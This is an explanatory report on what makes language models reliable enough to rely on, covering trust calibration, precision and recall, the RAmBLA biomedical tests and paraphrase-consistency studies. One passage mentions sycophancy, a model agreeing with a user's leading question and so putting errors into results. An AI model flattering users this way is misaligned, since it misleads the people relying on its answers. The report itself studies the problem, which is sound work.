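# What makes a language model reliable enough to rely on, and whether users' trust follows

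## What it means to rely on a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text that is likely to follow it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions. People use them to look up facts, summarise documents, write software and get advice, and in most of these uses somebody acts on the output. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the model gets that kind of task right and how much harm a mistake would do.

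Suppose a pharmacologist has 100 published trials of a blood-pressure drug and wants to know which report liver injury. Reading them all would take weeks, so she gives each paper to a model, asks for a yes or no with the relevant figures, and copies the results into a table for a review article.

### How a model produces an answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. It answers questions the same way. In an example from Stanford University lecture slides, the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and once the text reaches "Charles", the most probable next word is "Darwin". A paper that the user supplies becomes part of the text the model uses to compute these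 probabilities.

The probabilities come from training. According to course notes from Calvin University, the model processes a document up to some point, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and learns by raising the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers can train on much of the internet because nobody has to label the text, but this also means that nobody marks the sentences as true or false. The link between probability and truth is therefore indirect. People have written "Darwin" in that position far more often than any other name, so the likely continuation is also the correct one.

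The model computes a probability for every token even when a fact appears in a single paper, or nowhere, and the surrounding text still determines much of the answer's form. For example, "the trial enrolled" is followed by a number and then "patients". Some number will be the most likely, and the sentence reads just as smoothly if that number is wrong.

Developers add to this basic recipe by training models on graded answers and connecting them to search engines. Many current systems are also "reasoning" models, which generate and compare several outcomes before settling on an answer, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. These additions can greatly raise the share of correct answers, but fluency is still not evidence that an answer is correct. When a person writes well about liver enzymes, that is some sign that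 they know the subject, because the vocabulary takes years to acquire. A language model uses the same vocabulary whether its answer is right or wrong, so readers cannot use it to tell the two apart.

The pharmacologist's table can go wrong in at least four ways. First, she might ask "Did any patient develop liver injury?" while her colleague asks "Was liver injury observed in any participant?" The questions mean the same thing, but their different tokens lead to different probabilities, so a borderline paper may come out as a yes for one of them and a no for the other. Second, the only mention of liver injury may be in a footnote on page 14, while the model bases its answer on the abstract, which describes the drug as well tolerated. Third, the paper may not give the dose at which the injury occurred, and the model may fill in the drug's usual dose instead of answering that the paper does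 not give one. Fourth, she may run the same papers with the same question a week later and find that four answers have changed, either because the model chooses tokens randomly or because the company has updated it.

A model can have any of these faults without the others. For example, one that misses the footnote on every run, however the prompt is worded, gives stable but wrong answers, and one that finds every footnote may still invent the dose.

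### Reliability, trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Whether to trust a language model involves several questions. One is how reliable it is, meaning how dependably it does what people use it for across the wordings, documents and repetitions that occur in practice. *Update Opacity* (2026) uses the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of reliability, which is continued correct operation under expected conditions and over time. Some researchers use a separate term, "robustness", for performance that holds up under disturbances, as in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026). That distinction is hard to maintain for language models because users rarely type the same question in the same words. Rewording is therefore an expected condition, and reliability has to include handling it correctly.

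Trustworthiness, meaning whether the system deserves trust, is broader than reliability. A model might extract findings dependably while its operator passes unpublished manuscripts to a third party, in which case the pharmacologist would have good grounds to rely on its answers but not to give it her files. The standards that *Update Opacity* cites accordingly list privacy and accountability alongside reliability. The review *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) found a tension in the AI ethics literature between approaches that base trustworthiness on transparency and those that base it on demonstrated reliability, even if the system's inner workings are opaque. Tests that reword a question or hide a fact in a long document can provide evidence only of reliability.

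Trust and reliance, by contrast, belong to the person. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of decades of research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar machinery, defines trust as a person's attitude that a machine, or somebody else, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to a failure. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output, with or without checking it. The review links the two through a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. But trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust a controller and have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes too much effort to be worthwhile. A survey about trust therefore cannot replace observing what people do. Not every paper separates the terms. In *Trustworthy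 AI Software Engineers* (2026), trust covers both the decision and the disposition to rely, so it is worth checking what a given study measured.

The central idea in Lee and See is that trust should match what the system can do. Picture a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. On the diagonal, trust is calibrated. Above the diagonal lies overtrust, which leads to misuse. Below it lies distrust, which leads to disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The advice to designers is accordingly "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." (Calibration has another technical use for language models, where it means agreement between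 the confidence a model states and its actual rate of success.)

Users' trust has to match what the model can do on each kind of task. Lee and See use "specificity" for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function rather than the whole machine. The pharmacologist may have good reason to rely on the model's yes-or-no answers and little reason to rely on its doses, so a single level of trust will be wrong for one or the other. People are also easily misled about capability. In a survey of more than 1,400 people that Lee and See cite, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as response speed and photographs of the organisation. That research predates today's chatbots by many years, and applying it to them is an extrapolation, though fluent prose seems to be a similar surface feature.

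Many philosophers think that trusting someone takes more than expecting their help. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier held that to trust people is to rely on their good will toward us, not merely on their habits or fears. Kant's neighbours relied on his habits when they set their clocks by his regular walks. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. After someone poisons food in the local shop, customers may keep buying there because they have no alternative, or because they expect the new security guards to scare off poisoners.

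By this standard, a language model is the wrong kind of thing to trust. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) points out that AI systems have no goodwill toward us and no motive to act in our interests. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, concludes that "rational trust" in AI is only a form of reliance, and adds that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, take no stance on whether an AI system could ever be a person, but argue that anyone who treats a system purely as a tool should ask about its reliability, as with a calculator. They also note that Simion and Kelp disagree, holding that an artefact can be trustworthy without being a person because its functions bring norms that it is obliged to meet.

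Nguyen replies differently in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, arguing that one form of trust is to stop asking whether something will fail. A walker crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests it at every step. On an ordinary path, the same walker trusts the ground and thinks about other things. This kind of trust involves no goodwill. Nguyen's account describes the hazard with language models rather well. The pharmacologist relies on the model while she checks every tenth paper. If she stops because checking no longer occurs to her after a run of good results, she has come to trust it in Nguyen's sense.

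The practical dispute can be addressed without settling the philosophical one, because both sides accept that people rely on machines and can do so on good or bad grounds. Below, "trust" means the attitude that Lee and See describe, whether or not it is justified. "Overreliance" means acting on a wrong output that the person should have checked or rejected.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Nobody can match trust to capability without measuring capability. The usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule and, often, an answer key, which lets testers compare models on the same material. Suppose two experts read the pharmacologist's 100 papers and agree that 20 of them report liver injury. The model's answers might compare with theirs like this:

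| | Paper reports liver injury | Paper does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Model answers "no" | 8 | 77 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here (12 + 77) / 100, or 89%. That is only nine percentage points better than a program that always answers "no", which would score 80% and miss every case where the right answer is "yes".

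Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, 12 out of 15, or 80%. Recall is the share of the real cases that the model found, 12 out of 20, or 60%. F1 combines precision and recall in a single figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 0.69

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A cautious model that answered "yes" for only two papers, both correctly, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, while F1 is about 18%.

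F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but the pharmacologist should give recall more. She can catch the three false alarms by opening only the 15 papers marked "yes", but to catch the eight misses she would have to read the 85 marked "no", which is most of the work she hoped to avoid. Misses are also the more dangerous error in a drug safety review. The 60% recall therefore matters more to her than the 89% accuracy or the F1 of 0.69.

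A short program can score yes-or-no answers against a key, but it cannot easily score a paragraph that summarises a trial, because a correct summary can be written in many ways. Expert graders are slow and expensive, so testers often use a second language model, called a model judge, to grade the answers. Because the judge is also a language model, its verdicts can be wrong in all the ways described above.

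These errors distort the measured rate most when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 contain an invented statement. A judge that catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones will flag 18 bad answers and about 29 good ones. The published rate will be 4.7% when the true rate is 2%, and most of the flagged answers will be fine. If a better model halves the true rate to 1%, the same judge will report about 3.9%, so a 50% cut will look like a cut of about 18%. Worse, a judge may grade one model's style more leniently than another's, which can reverse a ranking. People can check the judge by grading a sample of the same answers, and a benchmark score from a judge that nobody has checked this way deserves little weight.

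### What a list of preconditions can settle

A condition is necessary if nothing succeeds without it, and sufficient if it guarantees success by itself, so one counterexample is enough to refute either claim. Critics of Baier's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, argue that goodwill is not necessary for trustworthiness, because we trust strangers without presuming it, and not sufficient, because a confidence trickster can count on your goodwill without trusting you.

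The program that always prints "no" is such a counterexample for language models. It gives the same answer under every rewording and on every run, and it never invents a dose, but it is useless. So stability and freedom from invention, even together, are not enough to justify relying on a model. A three-part proposal from biomedicine also requires the model to find everything relevant in the supplied papers. That rules out this program, but the three requirements are still not enough. A model could meet them all and faithfully report the findings of a fraudulent trial, or count as "liver injury" a mild change in enzymes that the pharmacologist would leave out.

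A list of preconditions can therefore show that a model is unsuitable for a use, but cannot by itself show that it is suitable. If a use requires stable answers, a model that gives unstable ones is ruled out, but one that gives stable answers may still be unsuitable for other reasons. To establish that a model is suitable, someone would have to show that the list is complete for that use and that benchmark scores carry over to the papers the pharmacologist is actually working with.

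Whether a property is necessary also depends on how the model is used. A hospital where hundreds of staff type their own questions needs answers that stay consistent when a question is reworded. The pharmacologist could manage with much less consistency if she runs one fixed question from a script and has tested that exact wording. She also does not need high precision if she means to open every paper marked "yes". But she cannot do without recall, because nothing in her procedure would bring the eight missed papers to her attention.

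## Three proposed preconditions and their first test

In *RAmBLA*, researchers at the drug company GSK and Imperial College London (Bolton, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2024) named robustness to rewording, high recall and a lack of hallucinations as "necessary criteria" for a model that helps scientists and health professionals query, summarise and extract information from biomedical documents. They turned each criterion into tests and ran them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the scores are out of date, but the test design is still worth examining because anyone who tests for these properties faces the same choices.

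### Why these three

The argument starts from the effort needed to check a model's output. Reading a trial report takes training and time, so even a specialist may find the output "difficult or laborious to verify". Users could tolerate frequent errors if checking were easy, because they would catch them, but when it is hard they depend much more on the model being right.

Bolton and colleagues define robustness as giving the same answer when changes to a prompt preserve its meaning, and not being pushed towards one answer by worked examples in the prompt. High recall means that the model finds all the relevant information, using only the document or only what it learned in training, as instructed. The hallucination criterion requires a model to refuse when it lacks the knowledge or the text to answer. This definition does not cover all hallucination, since a model given the right paper can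 still invent a dose, but their tests go somewhat further than the definition.

### The tasks

Most of the tasks use *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019), a set of questions built from biomedical articles whose titles are questions. One question is whether statins taken before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The model receives the question and the article's abstract without its conclusion. In this example, the remaining text reports that, among 221 patients, fibrillation occurred in 16% of the statin group and 33% of the others, so the right answer is "yes". Two annotators with medical training labelled 1,000 such items, one with the conclusion in view and one without, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Of the final labels, 55.2% were "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe". Bolton and colleagues dropped the "maybe"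 items, which left about 890.

Their baseline prompt tells the model to use the context provided, adds "Please answer the question with Yes or No", and then gives the abstract and the question. The robustness and recall tasks are variations on this prompt. One uses a question reworded by GPT-4. Others replace some characters with random ones to imitate typing errors, or put four solved examples before the question. For recall, GPT-4 rewrote each abstract to support the opposite answer, to test whether the models would answer from the altered text. A second recall task kept the original abstract and added two unrelated texts from the same dataset.

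The hallucination tasks mostly required free text. The models answered questions in a sentence, wrote the missing conclusion of an abstract, or inferred a question from its answer. Some of these questions came from BioASQ, a second biomedical dataset with expert-verified answers. In the last task, the prompt paired a question with an unrelated abstract and offered "Unknown" as a third option.

### The results

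| Task (measure) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline question (F1) | 0.836 | 0.848 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Reworded question (F1) | 0.819 | 0.836 | 0.728 | 0.780 |
| Three typing errors (F1) | 0.831 | 0.848 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Abstract with reversed meaning (F1) | 0.924 | 0.910 | 0.828 | 0.894 |
| Two unrelated texts added (F1) | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.599 | 0.484 |
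| One-sentence answer, PubMedQA (accuracy) | 0.952 | 0.929 | 0.897 | 0.942 |
| Written conclusion (F1) | 0.814 | 0.813 | 0.752 | 0.779 |
| Question written from answer, BioASQ (accuracy) | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.516 | 0.710 |
| No relevant text (share answering "Unknown") | 100% | 100% | 62% | 87% |

Rewording barely changed the scores. GPT-4's fell by 0.017 and Mistral's by 0.001, and the 95% intervals for GPT-4's two scores overlap (0.81 to 0.86 and 0.79 to 0.84). Three typing errors made no real difference either, but fifty lowered Llama's score to 0.663 and Mistral's to 0.701. GPT-3.5's small lead over GPT-4 may be due to the answer format. With three typing errors in the prompt, GPT-4 answered neither "yes" nor "no" about 8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for GPT-3.5.

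The solved examples had a much larger effect. For this task the researchers balanced the questions so that half had the answer "yes". Llama answered "yes" 22% of the time when the answers to the four examples ran no, yes, no, yes, and 99% of the time when they ran yes, no, yes, no. GPT-4 stayed between 47% and 57% across all eight sequences tested. Llama therefore looks robust to rewording but not to the order of the examples, although both tests belong to the same criterion. A pharmacologist who pasted four solved papers into her prompt could have changed most of the answers in her table by changing which paper came first.

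Adding unrelated text lowered the smaller models' scores more than the larger models'. GPT-4 lost about 6% of its baseline score, GPT-3.5 9%, Llama 20% and Mistral 38%. The abstracts average about 240 words, so three texts of that length are together far shorter than one full paper.

Mistral's score of 0.484 with two unrelated texts in its prompt is no better than chance if F1 is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". On that version, tossing a coin would score about 0.49 on the main question set. Bolton and colleagues do not specify which version they used, but their figures fit the average. The earlier liver-injury example used a different version, which counted only the "yes" answers. On balanced questions, a model that says "yes" 98% of the time and is otherwise guessing gets about 0.66 on the "yes" version and 0.35 on the average, and Llama scored 0.35 in that situation.

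Yet rewording had hardly affected the same model, and its one-sentence answers scored within 0.01 of GPT-4's. When a text was irrelevant, it answered "Unknown" 87% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama. Llama did better when irrelevant text appeared alongside the abstract it needed. Which model was more reliable therefore depends on whether the user expects missing information or documents that include irrelevant text.

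### What the tests measured

The recall scores do not measure document recall, the share of the relevant information in a text that the model finds and uses. Each item asks for one verdict on one abstract. A model can answer the statin question correctly from the single sentence comparing the two groups and overlook everything else, including which patients the surgeons left out. Often it does not have to interpret the figures, because the abstract also describes them in words, such as "significantly lower". Jin and colleagues found such descriptions in 75.5% of the 200 items they examined. Testing document recall requires listing the facts in a document and counting how many the model returns. Such a list would include the pharmacologist's footnote on page 14, but these tasks contain nothing like it.

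A different weakness of the task with reversed abstracts is that the rewriting may have made it easier. All four models did better on the rewritten texts than on the originals, and Bolton and colleagues suggest that the rewritten ones were easier to parse. Their published examples support this. One original abstract reports that 5 of 14 patients with Fournier's gangrene, a severe infection, died. In GPT-4's version all 14 survive, and the text ends by stating that the disease is no longer as dangerous as it once was. PubMedQA leaves out the conclusion so that readers have to work out the answer, but GPT-4's version supplies one. When Jin and colleagues tested a single annotator, accuracy was 78.0% without the conclusion and 90.4% with it. The models' high scores are consistent with following the supplied text, but an easier test could also explain them. Bolton and colleagues also acknowledge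 that they could not tell whether a rewritten abstract contradicted anything the models had learned in training.

GPT-4 wrote the study's rewordings and reversed abstracts, judged free text, and was one of the models tested. The paper describes no human check of the rewordings, so some may have changed a question's meaning and others may have changed almost nothing. GPT-4 may also have processed its own phrasing more easily than someone else's. It was the best judging method the researchers tried, but its F1 was only about 0.66 on one set of sentence pairs that people had labelled as equivalent or not, and about 0.80 on another. The gap between GPT-4's 0.952 and Mistral's 0.942 is too small to measure with a judge this inaccurate. The published intervals do not cover this error, because they come from resampling the questions with the judge's verdicts fixed.

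The judge may also have been lenient. On the same dataset, all four models scored 0.08 to 0.16 higher when they wrote a sentence than when they chose between "yes" and "no". The comparison is rough because the two measures differ, but writing the answer out should not be easier. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used a judge that was not one of the competing models and found the opposite. When the options were removed from multiple-choice medical exam questions, the average accuracy of current models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Those questions were different and offered more options, so this does not prove that GPT-4 marked too generously. It may have done so, because a sentence on the right topic can resemble the reference answer without agreeing with it.

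The other free-text tasks are poor at detecting invented content. To grade a written conclusion, GPT-4 answered the original question from that conclusion alone, and the researchers compared its answer with the key. A conclusion that invented the number of patients would pass if it still led to the correct answer. When models wrote a question from an answer, a sensible question counted as an error if it differed from the original, so Llama's 0.516 does not mean that it made things up half the time. The "Unknown" task comes closest to the stated criterion, but the prompt told the models when to use that option, and the text was plainly about something else, which is easier to notice than a missing dose in a paper on the right drug.

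Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model gets 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions right in the original wording and 82 right after rewording. It may have changed only two answers, or it may have corrected all 16 of its errors and made 18 new ones, changing 34 answers in total. Bolton and colleagues do not report how many answers changed, but later studies that compared answers one by one found that many can change while the average stays steady.

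They acknowledge that the models may have seen similar tasks in training, which would inflate the recall scores. They take the steady results under rewording as a sign that the models had not simply memorised the answers, but this is weak evidence because only the question changed and a model could still recognise the abstract. Dropping the "maybe" items also made the exam easier. Jin and colleagues used that label for papers that, for example, found an effect under some conditions and not others, and a drug reviewer can hardly skip those papers.

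PubMedQA still does little to show which model to rely on, even among newer models. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran 14 models on it in September 2026, with "maybe" included, and all of them scored between 74.8% and 81.6%, close to the 78.0% of a single human annotator. The 14 included both a model with 4 billion parameters and a flagship model. The same models ranged from 67.5% to 94.7% on questions from the US medical licensing exam.

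### What the researchers concluded

Bolton and colleagues judged that the models could be valuable in biomedicine "with appropriate human oversight", for instance by helping scientists review the literature. But they did not think people should delegate high-risk tasks to the models yet, such as those that affect patients, because experts find the outputs hard to verify.

The warning follows from the premise that checking is difficult and depends little on the scores. The researchers set no pass mark for any criterion, so no result could have shown a model to be ready, and GPT-4's perfect record on the "Unknown" task did not change their conclusion. Their encouragement about literature reviews is less well supported, because it cites high recall, which the tests measured least well. Oversight also requires someone to be able to check the output, which they say is difficult. It is most plausible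 where the model can cite a passage that the user can read in a minute. It helps much less with the 85 papers that the pharmacologist's model marked "no", because there is no passage to cite.

### Longer lists of criteria

Other published lists are much longer. In *Trustworthy LLMs*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023) sort the requirements for a trustworthy model into seven categories with 29 subdivisions. They chose them by surveying the literature and considering how many applications a failure would damage, and how badly. They do not claim to cover everything. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, also has seven headings. It treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition for trustworthiness and the base for the other six.

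| Property | Bolton and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers under rewording | Yes | Yes, as "inconsistency" under reliability | Only within robustness in general |
| Finding all relevant information | Yes | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| No invented statements | Yes | Yes, under reliability | Only within accuracy in general |
| Confidence that matches success | No | Yes, under reliability | No separate entry |
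| Safety, privacy and fairness | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance to attacks | No | Yes, under robustness | Yes, as "secure and resilient" |
| Explanations of outputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | No | No separate entry | Yes |

These lists use the word "robustness" differently. Liu and colleagues put most of what Bolton and colleagues call robustness under inconsistency. In Liu and colleagues' example, ChatGPT gave 8,900 as the value of 300 + 200 × 190, but gave the correct 38,300 when the user also asked for the steps. They reserve "robustness" for deliberate attacks and for conditions that differ from those in training. A model that scores well for robustness on one list may therefore never have been given the tests that the other list calls for.

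Document recall is the only property on the short list that is missing from both long lists. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which ChatGPT was given a text stating that a television series first aired in September 2006, but answered that the year was unspecified. They class this as hallucination. The answer does misdescribe the text, but a user would more naturally say that the model missed something, and tests that check only for invented facts could easily fail to detect the error.

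Most omissions from the short list are a matter of scope. Bolton and colleagues had one use in mind and wanted tests that a computer could score. They noted that other researchers were already evaluating safety and fairness. NIST wrote for every sector, and its *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and "use-case agnostic". Some of the framework's headings also concern organisations, and testers cannot tell from a model's answers who is accountable for them. Policy also shapes such lists. NIST is revising the framework, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

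Some of the omissions fall within reliability itself, so limited scope does not justify them. Liu and colleagues include miscalibrated confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, under reliability. Both directly affect how much work it takes to check the model's answers. If the model's confidence were well calibrated, the pharmacologist would know which of the "no" papers to open first. Sycophancy could put errors in her table if she typed "I assume there was no liver injury?", and a test that rewords neutral questions without changing their meaning would never detect it. Repeatability is also missing. Bolton and colleagues ran each of their randomised tasks once, whereas later work on agents treats getting the same result on repeated runs as one of four dimensions of reliability.

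Whichever criteria are used, NIST says accuracy should be measured on realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. Short abstracts with yes-or-no titles, for example, do not represent 100 full trial reports. NIST also says that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which is a reason not to average scores across criteria. For someone who gives a model folders of mixed documents, Mistral's score of 0.484 with unrelated text added should count for more than its 0.942 on one-sentence answers.

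## Robustness to paraphrase

Bolton and colleagues found that rewording barely changed their models' average scores, but they did not report how many individual answers changed. Other studies have compared answers one by one.

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether BERT, an early language model that fills gaps in sentences, gave the same answer when a sentence was reworded. For example, BERT had to name the same television channel after "*Homeland* premiered on" and "*Homeland* originally aired on". The large version of BERT got 48.1% of facts right when tested with one standard sentence per fact, but only 29.5% when it had to be right under every wording. A simple program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact was right 23.1% of the time, whatever the wording.

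Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, extended the idea to free text. They compared the meanings of replies, since two replies can agree without sharing many words. Answers varied much more when the software picked tokens with some randomness than when it always picked the most probable one. Both papers call this property "consistency", but this report uses that word for getting the same result when the identical task is run again.

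### The steps of a test

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete recent test. The pharmacologist's question, "Did any patient develop liver injury?", can illustrate the five steps of its procedure.

1. **Generate rewordings.** GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each question several times. Each request carries a hint, such as reordering the clauses or adopting a formal or casual tone.
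2. **Remove near-copies.** The software counts the words that two questions share and divides by the length of the shorter one. It drops any rewording that scores 0.8 or more. "Did any patient develop a liver injury?" shares all six words of the original, so it goes. "Was liver injury observed in any participant?" shares three of the six, so it stays.
3. **Verify the meaning.** GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the two questions ask for the same thing. A second model then checks that each one implies the other.
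4. **Run the model without random sampling.** The software takes the most probable token every time, so that a changed answer should come from the changed wording and not from chance.
5. **Grade and compare.** Factual answers receive one of three labels: correct, incorrect or not attempted. Four model judges vote, and a label stands only if at least three agree, including both of the GPT judges.

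Near-copies make a model look more robust to paraphrase than it is. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit in which 8 of 50 maths questions had rewordings identical to one another. Without random sampling, identical text produces identical answers, so these pairs count as stable even if the model is sensitive to wording.

### When the test is at fault

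A rewording that changes the meaning has the opposite effect. Suppose the generator produces "Did the drug injure any participant's liver?" and one patient in the trial caught viral hepatitis. The right answer to the original question is "yes", but the answer to the new one may be "no", so a model that gets both right will look unstable. The two-way check in step 3 should catch this, because an injury caused by the drug implies that a patient had an injury, but not the reverse.

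Strong models make such mistakes too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol received an incomplete survey question without its answer options and wrote five versions that nobody could answer with those options. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) screened 285 rewritten prompts with two independent model judges and kept the 262 that neither judge rejected.

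Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs of questions. The human verdicts agreed with the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Even with agreement this high, errors accumulate when each question has many rewordings. If 5% of rewordings were faulty and every question had eight, about a third of the questions would have at least one faulty version (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%). This would usually not change the result of a majority vote over the wordings, but it would distort a measure that requires the right answer on every wording.

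Faghih and colleagues repeated their analysis of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using only the rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted. The share of questions on which a model's original result differed from its majority result fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5. The team concludes that its findings hold under stricter filtering, which is clearly true for the weaker models. But when a model has fewer real failures, a larger share of its measured failures comes from the test itself, so results for strong models need the most carefully checked rewordings.

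Grading can also create instability. According to Faghih and colleagues, a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues found that trivial formatting changes could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity. They asked the model Gemma-2 science questions using 12 different sets of instructions. When software scored the answer options by the probabilities Gemma-2 gave them, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%. When a model judge graded the written answers instead, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 versions fell from 28 points to half a point.

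This is a good reason to distrust dramatic swings in older studies, but it does not show that individual answers are stable. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions but not the questions, and their main results are averages. In a sample of answers that they had people grade, the 12 answers to a question were all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found low agreement between model judges' verdicts when researchers reworded the judges' instructions. Faghih and colleagues kept the grading instructions fixed for this reason.

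### How an average stays still

Suppose a tester puts ten questions to a model, each in its original wording and in four rewordings:

| Question | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 5 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 6 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
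| 7 | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 8 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 9 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 10 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| **Right** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For four of the ten questions, whether the model answers correctly depends on the wording. A tester who looked only at the bottom row would miss this and call the model perfectly robust, because every column contains five right answers. Under most rewordings, the model's answer to question 5 changes from right to wrong and its answer to question 6 changes from wrong to right, so the total stays the same.

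Faghih and colleagues define measures that show this. The next table gives those measures for the ten questions and for GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the model must answer from memory.

| Measure | Definition | Ten questions | GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Share of questions right in the benchmark's own wording | 50% | 38.3% |
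| Average accuracy | Share of wordings answered correctly for each question, averaged over questions | 50% | 37.4% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | Share of questions whose most frequent label is "correct" | 50% | 38.4% |
| Mismatch rate | Share of questions whose original label differs from the most frequent one | 20% | 13.9% |
| Non-determinism rate | Share of questions that receive at least two different labels | 40% | 29.7% |
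| Accuracy on at least one wording | Share of questions right at least once | 70% | 49.2% |
| Accuracy on all wordings | Share of questions right every time | 30% | 25.0% |

The name "non-determinism" is misleading, because the test turns off random sampling and varies the wording instead. The 29.7% figure may be too low, since another breakdown in the paper implies about 39%.

GPT-4.1's majority-vote accuracy differs from its original accuracy by 0.1 points, but the label changed for about 145 of the 1,040 questions, according to counts worked out from the published percentages. The model answered about 398 questions correctly in the original wording. The majority vote turned about 45 of these into failures and about 46 of the other questions into successes, a net gain of one. The remaining 54 or so changes were between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which do not affect accuracy.

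Even these measures miss some changes, because they label two different wrong answers, such as two wrong years, "incorrect". On the maths problems, Faghih and colleagues could compare the numbers themselves. For GPT-3.5, two randomly chosen wordings of a problem had a 16% chance of differing in whether the answer was right, and a 24% chance of leading to different answers.

The same cancelling appears across their 13 models and four datasets. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points and never by more than 7.3, while mismatch rates reached 23%. These are selected results on TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt models to repeat common misconceptions:

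| Model | Original accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy | Mismatch rate | Right at least once | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 52.7% | 16.5% | 69.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 56.3% | 16.4% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.2% | 62.4% | 13.7% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
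| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning | 81.8% | 81.8% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 69.8% |

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found something similar with 34 models and six multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, a model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions across six wordings. Most models also lost some accuracy, but their ranking hardly changed. A conventional benchmark can therefore help someone choose between two models while giving little indication of whether a particular answer would change if the question were reworded.

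The 15% to 30% figure is less secure than those from Faghih and colleagues. To show that their rewordings kept the meaning, Lunardi and colleagues point out that the number of distinct answers rose steadily as they added versions. But that number can never fall as versions are added, so faulty rewordings would also have made it rise.

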